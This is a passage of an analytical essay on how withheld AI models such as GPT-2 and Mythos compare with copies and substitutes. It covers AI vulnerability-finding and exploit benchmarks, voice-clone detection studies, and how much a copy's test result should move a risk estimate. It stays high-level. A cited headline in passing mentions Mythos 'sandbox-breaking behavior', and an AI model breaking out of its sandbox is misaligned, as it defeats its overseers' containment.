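Human help is harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic announced that Mythos had "fully autonomously identified and then exploited" the FreeBSD flaw. The blog flyingpenguin objected that most readers would picture a model starting from nothing, not one working inside Carlini's scaffolds. The complaint about the wording is fair, but Carlini hadn't designed the scaffolds for FreeBSD in particular, so they gave little help specific to this target. A developer can settle such disputes by listing everything a person did after choosing the target, and by letting an outsider run the same scaffold on a program the outsider chooses.

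A developer can also present success on one or two cases as a general ability. Mythos built a working attack 181 times in Anthropic's Firefox test, but flyingpenguin points out that its success rate falls to 4.4% when the top two flaws are left out. Most of those attacks therefore show only that Mythos can exploit two flaws very reliably. If the developer publishes results case by case, readers can check for this in a minute by removing the best one or two cases and recalculating the success rate.

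The choice of unit also matters. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos could steal $35 million in a simulation of 12 faulty smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), about 75% more than the next-best model. They attributed the gap to Mythos being the only model to exploit all 12. A single contract that holds a lot of money can make up most of a dollar total, so the number of contracts each model exploited would have been more informative.

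Finally, a developer can correctly describe what a model can do but be wrong about what would happen if it were released. This prediction takes the longest to check because someone first has to release the model or a similar one.

### GPT-2 after the full release

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, nine months after announcing it, and wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had noticed some talk of using the model for spam and phishing.

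Outside researchers had meanwhile found good reasons to take the ability seriously. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was, and the full model's text averaged 6.91 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four different ideologies. Shortly before the full release, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a smaller public GPT-2 to submit 1,001 invented comments to a US government website collecting opinions on a change to Medicaid in Idaho. The invented comments made up more than half of the total, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did about as well as if they had guessed. Weiss then withdrew them.

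No large campaign built on GPT-2 has been publicly reported since, but that is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it sounds. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a thousand came from GPT-2. Out of 1,000 posts, it would flag about one by GPT-2 and 50 by people, so 98% of the flagged posts would be human. Anyone using the detector to look for a small campaign would probably have given up.

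OpenAI was roughly right about what GPT-2 could do, but the harm it feared never visibly arrived. There was no flood of fake news, which would probably have been noticed. The Cornell ratings also suggest that the last stage of withholding achieved little, since the next size down, which anyone could already download, scored 6.72.

### Mythos in other people's hands

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview sooner than they did to the full GPT-2, and their reports disagree. In the best-known complaint, *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) recounts that he signed a contract for access, waited for weeks, and then accepted someone else's offer to scan curl with Mythos. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, his team concluded that only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes,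 and the other was an ordinary bug. The scan report also explained about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He could compare Mythos with other AI tools, which had led to between two and three hundred fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He also gave the two best objections to his conclusion, which are that the earlier tools searched curl when easier bugs were still there to find, and that curl is only one program.

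The first objection weakened somewhat in June, when others found many vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos had missed. AISLE (2026) reported finding six of the 18 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in its 24 June release. According to SecurityWeek, four of the 18 were of medium severity and the rest were low. One of AISLE's six had been in the code since 2001, so Mythos certainly had the chance to find it.

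Much the same happened in August, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Stenberg wrote on 24 August that Mythos had reported finding nothing more, and within a day AISLE had sent him 29 reports. Six of them became published vulnerabilities, again all of low severity. This comparison is better than most in the field because Stenberg had published the empty result before AISLE's reports arrived, and curl's maintainers decided which reports counted as vulnerabilities.

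But AISLE didn't name the models in its system or give its costs. Its result shows that a good system can find more flaws than Mythos did in the set-up used on curl, but not that a weaker model can. The five flaws that Anthropic's own scanner found in November support the same conclusion. Anthropic doesn't say which model the scanner uses, and some of the code was new by then, but the empty list in August plainly didn't mean that curl had no flaws.

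The Firefox case looks different. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla, the browser's maker, as saying it fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had identified. Its earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Many retellings leave out Mozilla's qualification, quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, that it had seen no bug an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The bugs were of a familiar kind, though Mythos found them faster and in greater numbers than before.

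The two results are compatible because several AI tools had already checked curl, while Firefox is a much larger program in which Opus 4.6 had probably left many vulnerabilities undiscovered. The Firefox counts of 271 for Mythos and 22 for Opus 4.6 don't show that Mythos was twelve times better, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. A larger count by Epoch AI may also reflect greater effort. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May, but Anthropic had meanwhile promised up to $100 million in credits for the search. Running Opus 4.6 over the same version of Firefox on the same budget would have helped to separate the effect of the model from that of the spending.

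XBOW, a company that sells automated attacks on its customers' own websites, compared models under equal conditions. Its agents had up to 80 actions to find a known flaw in a website and prove that it could be exploited. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the site's source code. (If Opus missed 20 flaws out of 100, the first figure would mean that Mythos missed about 12.) Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller when XBOW counted actions. Per token, Mythos was far more precise than either model. It wasn't the best per dollar, so XBOW advised that giving another model several tries may be wiser than giving Mythos one.

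Ziegler also found that Mythos tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. Stenberg made a similar complaint about OSS-Scanner. Mythos correctly judged whether a command was safe to run on a customer's site 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6.

Mythos's lead was clearest in building attacks. ExploitBench, a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, gives a model 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, with the browser's defences switched on. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos used 21 of them to run code of its own choosing. No other model, including GPT-5.5, did this with any of the flaws when using the same scaffold, though one other model did it with two flaws using a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but Lee and Brumley verified the transcripts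 it gave them. Lee also recognised one of the attacks as a plan that he and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complicated.

Some of the less flattering comparisons tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview or a different skill. Epoch AI points out that testers used two versions of the model, an early one and the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, and AISI used it for its first results. Schneier (2026) based the title *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* on AISI's comparison, but AISI had tested the models on hacking puzzles and attacks on simulated networks, not on searching source code for unknown flaws. AISI later tested the April version, which completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed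 all ten.

The early version doesn't explain every weak result, and it produced some strong ones. Mozilla found its 271 flaws with an early version, and XBOW, which got access about a month before the announcement, probably used one too. Epoch AI estimates that the April version is seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. These ranges overlap, so the index alone leaves some doubt about the size of the lead.

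The worst result for Mythos came in August, from Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). Semgrep tested a kind of access-control flaw that lets a user open somebody else's records by changing, for example, an account number in a request. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 of these flaws in four programs, which made it possible to calculate both

recall = real flaws found / all real flaws

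precision = correct reports / all reports

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws, a recall of 13.9%, with a precision of 80%. It ranked fifth of 17 on precision but fifteenth on recall. Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 38.2%, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had 24.4%. Another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, beat Mythos on both measures at $4.29 a run, though its lead in recall was about three flaws.

Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep also used a language model to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws, but used fixed rules for the other systems. The product may have affected the result more than the model did. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three scaffolds, its recall varied by a factor of 6.5, and in one of them it did worse than Mythos. So the test is poor evidence about the limits of Mythos, though it is good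 evidence that a company shouldn't rely on Claude Security alone to find this kind of flaw.

### When similar models became public

Anthropic's own general release tested very little of this, because Fable 5 came out in June with hacking requests blocked (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its successor, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 10 November 2026), but other companies had run the experiment long before then.

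On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 was far worse at building attacks than the April version of Mythos. This weakens the sceptics' argument against Anthropic that GPT-5.5 was on general sale by May and no catastrophe followed.

Open-weight models were a harder test, since nobody can switch them off. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign of harm, and he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April. He was answering people like the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos.

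*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several groups using GPT-5.6 Sol then found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could use the flaws to take over the computer running a site. The plan was to distribute the repair before announcing the flaws, but news of them leaked more than six hours early. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), titled after the name some people gave the episode, reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October. The skill needed to find such flaws had become common. Dan Lorenc, who shipped repaired versions ahead of time, said his team had found the same flaw independently on the night it first heard that something was coming in PHP.

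In the same month, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) described extortionists who were also using AI to break into systems and steal data, with a person approving the steps. They had targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

At the end of October, Lambert still largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. He added that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, which is one reason a dangerous flaw doesn't immediately cause widespread damage.

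These events fit Anthropic's forecast of a "tumultuous" transition better than they fit either a catastrophe or a marketing stunt. They can't show what an open release in April would have done, because defenders had spent the six months in between making repairs. Anthropic's forecast about timing is easier to check. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that models at the level of Mythos would become widely available within six to twelve months. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, performed comparably to Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

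### Makers of copies exaggerate too

Developers of substitutes have their own reasons to exaggerate, and the same checks work on their claims. In March 2023, Vicuna's developers claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. They had put 80 questions to both models and asked GPT-4 to mark each answer from 1 to 10. Vicuna got 638 points in total and ChatGPT 693, which is 92%. Because the scale starts at 1, a model that earned the lowest mark on every question would still get 80 points and be credited with 12% of ChatGPT's quality. Vicuna's developers called their evaluation "non-scientific" from the start, but the 90% figure spread more widely than that caveat.

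In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. It was based on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained to notice and correct its own mistakes. Shumer reported scores level with those of the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis tested the weights that anyone could download and found that the model did worse than ordinary Llama. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers access to a version on a private server, which did better. Users then found signs that a hosted version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, who had trained the model, denied this. In October he published new scores, several of them close to the original claims, and said that a bug in his test code had inflated some of the other original scores.

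A developer's server could be running any model, so the way to check the claim is to test only the published weights. Anyone who accepted the first announcement would have concluded that a small team could match the leading laboratories in a few weeks, and that withholding a model was therefore futile.

### Hype, a weak test or a real gap

Each explanation for a gap leads us to expect different results. If the developer exaggerated, the original should perform worse for independent users than the developer claimed. If the test was weak, the substitute should perform better when someone puts more effort into getting good results from it. If the gap is real, neither should happen.

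| Case | Did the original disappoint independent users? (Hype predicts yes) | Did the substitute improve with effort? (A weak test predicts yes) | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Leahy's copy | No, people found its text credible | Yes, the Brown students' copy came close | Weak copy |
| ChatGPT and small imitation models | No | On one narrow task, but not in general | Real gap |
| Voicebox and the copy by Ju and colleagues | Nobody could run it, but Meta's samples scored well | Yes, another team's copy raised similarity from 0.48 to 0.66 | Weak copy |
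| VALL-E and its small copies | Nobody could run it | Yes, a new codec cut word errors from 6.4% to 3.3% | Weak copy, hype untested |
| Mythos at finding flaws | Yes in curl, no in Firefox | Yes, Opus 4.6 went from 0 of 8 to 3 of 3 on the OpenBSD flaw | Weak tests and some hype |
| Mythos at building attacks | No, it succeeded with 21 of 41 flaws | Barely, from none to 2 of 41 with another scaffold | Real gap in April 2026 |

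Mythos needs two rows because Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, and only one claim has held up well. This also explains much of the disagreement with Stenberg and AISLE, who were talking mostly about finding flaws.

The second column can mislead when independent users set up the original badly. The table omits Semgrep's result for that reason, since nobody knows whether Mythos or Claude Security was at fault. An improvement counts in the third column only if it comes from effort rather than a newer, more capable model. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 came much closer to Mythos than Opus 4.6 did, which solved only 15 of the tasks. This shows how quickly a rival narrowed the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap in April was imaginary.

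The speech models are the least settled cases. A better copy shows that the earlier copy was weak, but not whether the original was as good as its developer's samples. No independent test or serious copy of VALL-E 2 is on record, so nobody outside Microsoft can say whether the company exaggerated.

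## Turning a measured gap into a risk estimate

A real gap between a withheld model and its substitute is only a difference in test scores. To turn it into a risk estimate, an evaluator has to ask how much harm the capability could do and how much of that harm a release would add. People often treat these as one question, but a substitute's result can raise one answer and lower the other.

### Total harm and marginal risk

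Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure marginal risk against what people can already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals using existing voice-cloning tools steal $100 million a year, and would steal $110 million if a developer released a better model. The marginal risk of that release is $10 million a year. If outsiders then publish an equally good copy, criminals will steal $110 million whatever the developer does. The marginal risk of releasing the original falls to about zero, but the public is $10 million a year worse off. A successful copy therefore weakens the case for withholding the original, and is also evidence that the capability is already widespread.

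When a poor copy fails to cause a harm, that is weak evidence about either quantity, because the original may still be able to cause it and another team may have a better copy. For example, Connor Leahy's weak copy of GPT-2 and the Brown students' good one appeared in the same year.

The estimate also depends on what people can already use. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recount that in January 2024 tens of thousands of voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician had made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that clones voices for as little as $5 a month. Microsoft announced VALL-E 2 five months later. Anyone estimating the marginal risk of releasing that model, however good it is, has to subtract what ElevenLabs'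 customers could already do. A commercial service lowers the marginal risk of publishing weights by less than an equally good open-weight model does, because the company can ban a customer but nobody can ban someone who has downloaded the weights.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for such an estimate: name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of added risk, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they stressed that this did not make the studies wrong. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune open image models to depict a particular person. The rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and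 needs redoing, because open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. The method leaves out the benefits of a release and any danger that nobody has thought of yet.

OpenAI asked about both quantities before it published the weights of its GPT-OSS models in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI first asked whether attackers could tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology or hacking, a level at which it expects a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. It concluded that they could not. It then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near GPT-OSS-120b's level on most of the biology tests.

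*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports results for versions that OpenAI had tuned for misuse. They scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and never beat it at hacking. OpenAI had rated o3 below High. On biology tests run with the outside group SecureBio, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints, so that test could not rank them. The team concluded that releasing the model would add little risk, and OpenAI released it.

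OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, and it had not tuned the rival models in the same way. But this probably made the rivals look weaker than they were, and so made GPT-OSS's contribution look larger. Tuning the rivals in the same way would therefore strengthen the conclusion.

Wallace and colleagues also warned against looking at marginal risk alone, because small increases can add up to a dangerous level. If each of ten releases raised expected harm by 7%, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the harm would almost double (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97).

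### How far a failed copy should move an estimate

GPT-OSS was OpenAI's own model, so OpenAI could test the thing it meant to release. Outsiders who have only a copy of a withheld model need to work out how much the copy's result tells them about the original. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does this. Let C mean that the withheld model has the dangerous capability, and F that the copy fails the test:

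P(C given F) = P(F given C) × P(C) / [P(F given C) × P(C) + P(F given not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose an evaluator starts at 50%. The copy is weak, so it fails 95% of the time even when the original has the capability. When the original lacks it, the copy fails 99% of the time. The copy fails, and the estimate becomes

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 49%

Suppose there are 200 withheld models, of which 100 have the capability. Their weak copies produce 95 failures in the capable group and 99 in the other, so capable models account for 49% of the 194 failures. The evaluator learns almost nothing from a failure, because the weak copies nearly always fail whether or not the withheld model has the capability.

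Now suppose the evaluator treats the copy as if it were the original and expects only a 10% chance of failure if the capability exists. Of the 109 expected failures, 10 now come from cases where the capability exists, so the estimate after the same failed test drops to 9%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% is a failure rate for the original, which nobody has tested.

The table varies only that figure. Every row assumes a starting estimate of 50% and a 99% chance of failure when the original lacks the capability.

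| Chance that the copy fails although the original is capable | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 83% |
| 80% | 45% | 95% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 20% | 17% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 99% |

A copy's failure is informative only when the copy would probably have succeeded if the original could. Even if the copy matches a capable original half the time, a failure lowers the estimate only to about a third. A success is informative in every row, provided that copies rarely succeed when the original can't. When success is equally likely either way, as it was for three of the models in AISLE's FreeBSD test, it shouldn't change the estimate.

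Mistaking the weak copy for the original does more damage when the developer has already given good evidence. If the estimate starts at 90%, the copy's failure should leave it there, but an evaluator who makes this mistake lowers it to 48% and so discards most of the developer's evidence.

Repeating the test lowers the estimate only modestly, from 50% to about 40% if ten weak copies fail independently. Later failures add little evidence if they have the same cause as the first. This is the case for ten runs of one badly trained copy, and may be for ten copies made from the same public data.

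Usually an evaluator doesn't know how good the copy is. Someone who gives equal weight to the 95% and 10% figures should use their average, 52.5%, which puts the estimate at 35% after a failure. It is better to test the copy first on tasks the original has been shown to do. Leahy's GPT-2 fell so far short of OpenAI's published scores that nobody who had seen the comparison could have justified the 10% figure. A copy that managed eight of ten such tasks might justify a figure of 20%, if the dangerous task is about as hard as those ten.

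### Fake voices and the people who hear them

Researchers often estimate the danger of fake speech by measuring how many fakes listeners catch. The result depends on which model made the fakes, and researchers can use only models they have access to.

*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) used VITS, a public model, to imitate one English speaker and one Mandarin speaker. Of the 529 listeners, 260 judged whether single clips were real and caught 73% of the fakes. The rest heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86% of the time, but the victim of a fraudulent call seldom has a real version for comparison. Hearing five labelled fakes beforehand raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points.

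Mai and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of spotting fakes confirmed the fakes' potential for misuse. They also wrote that VITS was an older approach and that their figures might not hold for the best current ones. They weren't testing VITS as a substitute for any particular withheld model, but anyone who applied the 73% figure to VALL-E or Voicebox was using VITS as one.

Barrington and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had not used the best commercial voices. They cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs and played single clips to 300 listeners, who caught 60.8% of the fakes. The listeners missed 39%, compared with 27% for VITS, so an estimate based on VITS would have been almost a third too low. They recognised real speech about as often as Mai's listeners did (67.4% against 67.8%), so they weren't simply more trusting. However, the two studies used different speakers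 and clips, so the voice model may not explain the whole difference.

Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial, which makes this test closer to a real impersonation. The median listener judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in 83% of pairs, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

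Comparing many models in a single study avoids the differences between experiments. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game with fakes from 138 systems. Players caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, 65.9% of those from models that work like VALL-E, and 76.8% of those from flow-matching models, the family that includes Voicebox. A researcher who tested only flow-matching models would have found that 23% of fakes went undetected, compared with 39% for commercial services.

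Müller and Choong's main finding was that people had become worse at recognising real speech. Players recognised 64.1% of real clips in 2026, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021, while the share of fakes they caught barely changed, falling from 72.9% to 71.2%. The researchers concluded that people had become more suspicious but no worse at hearing the signs of a fake. However, people who call more clips fake should catch more fakes, and these players caught slightly fewer, so telling real from fake had probably become harder as well.

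In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) came closest to comparing originals with copies. They had open and commercial models clone the same two actors' voices, asked native US English speakers whether each clip was human, and separately collected quality ratings out of 100.

| Source of the voice | Clips taken for human (%) | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 71 | 85 |
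| Real recordings | 71 | 75 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 70 | 80 |
| F5-TTS (open) | 50 | 71 |
| XTTS (open) | 42 | 77 |
| VoiceCraft (open) | 31 | 49 |

Listeners judged the commercial voices to be human as often as they did real people. They judged the best open model to be human about 20 percentage points less often, a difference far larger than the margin of error of about 4 points. None of the open models was a copy of a commercial one, so this gap comes from testing a different voice and doesn't measure how much worse a copy would be.

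Quality ratings don't reliably predict how often a synthetic voice will fool people. XTTS scored slightly higher than real speech on quality but was taken for human far less often. Varadhan and colleagues suspected that listeners rating quality reward a voice for resembling the reference recording and overlook a faint digital sound, which gives the voice away when they have to decide whether it is human. The open voice models that matched or beat real speech in naturalness ratings may therefore still be taken for human less often.

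If a fraudster's income rises in proportion to the share of people fooled, replacing F5-TTS with ElevenLabs would raise it by about 40% (70 ÷ 50 = 1.4). That increase matters, but it wouldn't turn a minor danger into a catastrophe, and it could easily matter less than how many calls the fraudster can afford or how plausible the story is. The real detection rate is also probably lower for every model, because listeners in most of these experiments knew they were listening for fakes, unlike a parent answering the phone.

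Human actors can be misleading substitutes too. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, ran five randomised experiments with 2,215 people. Participants found the same fake speeches harder to spot when the audio was synthetic than when a voice actor did the imitation. An estimate based on actors would have understated the danger of the synthetic voices.

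### Detectors trained on yesterday's fakes

Software that detects fakes lowers the expected harm, so its accuracy belongs in a risk estimate. Developers train and test such software on the fakes they can get, which may differ greatly from the ones in circulation.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how publicly available detectors performed on their original test data and on material that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The collection contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, drawn from 88 websites and in 52 languages. A team of seven labelled each item real or fake by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation.

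The detectors were measured by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5.

| Detector | Type | AUC on original test data | AUC on fakes from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 |
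| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Chandra and colleagues give the average fall as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores they list for their three video detectors give an average fall of about 41%. These percentages understate the loss. Guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that falls by 50% from a perfect score of 1 does no better than guessing.

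Commercial detectors did better, but the best were 89% accurate for audio, 82% for images and 78% for video. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the labelling team could not trace a clip, it labelled the clip fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed that it was.

Newer generators are only one reason for the fall. People tended to submit items they couldn't judge for themselves, so the collection is harder than a random sample of what circulates. Background music also misled the audio detectors, even after retraining. The video results give some idea of how much the newer generators contributed. Two of the detectors were on average 21 points less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models such as Sora than on other videos. After retraining on part of the 2024 collection, the difference shrank to about 5 points, which suggests that most of it came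 from the detectors' earlier training data. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) also describes the problem as general, citing audits that found the same weakness in commercial tools tested on real political fakes.

UFD's original test data included pictures from DALL-E mini, the volunteers' small imitation of DALL-E. A detector trained on that imitation can do badly on pictures from an OpenAI model. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained two detectors on DALL-E mini's pictures and tested them on pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 2. One got 41.0% right and the other 23.7%. Retraining the better detector with 500 DALL-E 2 pictures raised its accuracy on that model to 86.7%.

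The experiment can't show that using a copy caused this gap. Wu and colleagues treated DALL-E mini as an earlier version of DALL-E 2, but different people built it. The comparison therefore mixes two changes, from a copy to an OpenAI model and from an older generation to a newer one. A change of generation alone can cause a similar gap. In the same paper, a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 caught 98.4% of that model's pictures but only 36.7% of those from a later version of Stable Diffusion.

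### How far experts move

Biology has some of the clearest evidence of how experts change a risk estimate when they learn more about what models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

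The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when the researchers added safeguards: closed weights and protection against jailbreaks for the leading models, and a legal duty on companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The study tested these safeguards together, so it doesn't show what withholding a model would achieve on its own.

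Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the median expert's risk estimate should then have changed to about 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that people did not change their estimates by nearly that much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and experts some months after o3's result, and the median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The definition was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The panel was also different, so the surveys can't show that anyone ignored their own forecast, but people seem to give a test score less weight once it has arrived than when it was hypothetical.

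Parry and colleagues studied how the panel would react to a trial with real people. The nonprofit Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three main tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (about four) did so.

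With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. If the true success rate with AI were 11.5%, four or fewer successes would occur about one time in twenty. The trial does rule out a true rate of 27%.

Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the researchers asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose to 0.7%. Both changes are far smaller than the tenfold cut in the odds made by the evaluator who mistook a weak copy for the original. This is partly because an outbreak depends on much besides a model's ability, including whether anyone tries to cause one.

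These forecasters were responding to tests of actual models, not of copies. None of the studies of listeners, detectors or forecasters isolates how testing a copy instead of the original affects a risk estimate. A direct experiment would be cheap with a model such as GPT-2, for which both the original and a copy now exist. Researchers could randomly assign evaluators to two groups, show one the original's results and the other the results of Leahy's copy, tell both groups only that the scores came from "GPT-2", and compare their risk estimates.

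## How substitutes shape what the press, officials and the public believe

Most people hear about a withheld model from news stories, columns and social media, and few see the test behind a claim. Writers shorten a result when they pass it on, usually cutting the test conditions first. This happened in different ways to the GPT-2 copies, DALL-E mini and AISLE's test of the Mythos flaws.

### GPT-2, from a student's essay to a vulnerability database

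In June 2019 Connor Leahy announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless somebody talked him out of it. His long essay defending the plan treated the copy as equal to OpenAI's model. OpenAI researchers spoke to him for an hour but didn't change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, then persuaded him that researchers should learn to respect each other's safety concerns before somebody built a truly dangerous model. Six days after the essay, Leahy announced that he would keep his copy private.

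By then Leahy had learned how weak his copy was, so most of the danger in releasing it was gone, and he admitted his decision was largely symbolic. People had spent days arguing over the release of a dangerous model that he didn't have.

He linked to the correction in the first paragraph of his follow-up, but some readers still learned of it late. One of them, who wrote a long forum post about the affair, had formed most of their opinions believing the copy was full strength. They learned otherwise only while writing the post, and revised it after a commenter stressed that the copy was weaker than the smallest GPT-2.

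Gokaslan and colleagues at Brown University made a better-supported claim. They wrote that "two masters students, with no prior experience in language modeling" could replicate many of OpenAI's results, and concluded that an overwhelming number of interested parties could do the same. They also defended releasing their copy, arguing that large language models are the best tools for detecting text that such models generate.

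The phrase about the two students is accurate but makes the job sound easier than it was. Their post had two other authors, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, who were on Brown's faculty. The students also had Grover's public code and free computing from Google. Without the free computing, the project would have cost too much for most hobbyists but for few companies or governments.

Wired's headline was "OpenAI Said Its Code Was Risky. Two Grads Re-Created It Anyway". In March 2023 a public database of AI vulnerabilities added the story, recording that researchers at Brown had "successfully replicated the model" (AVID, 2023). The entry left out the students' own qualification, "many of the results", and their failure to clarify with OpenAI how it had evaluated the original.

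AVID correctly concluded that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could also have rebuilt GPT-2, and other groups' rebuilds of the model support this. But readers may take "replicated" to mean that the copy equalled GPT-2, which similar perplexities can't show. AVID's entry also omits Leahy's earlier failed attempt, and it classes the case as model theft, although nobody had stolen anything from OpenAI.

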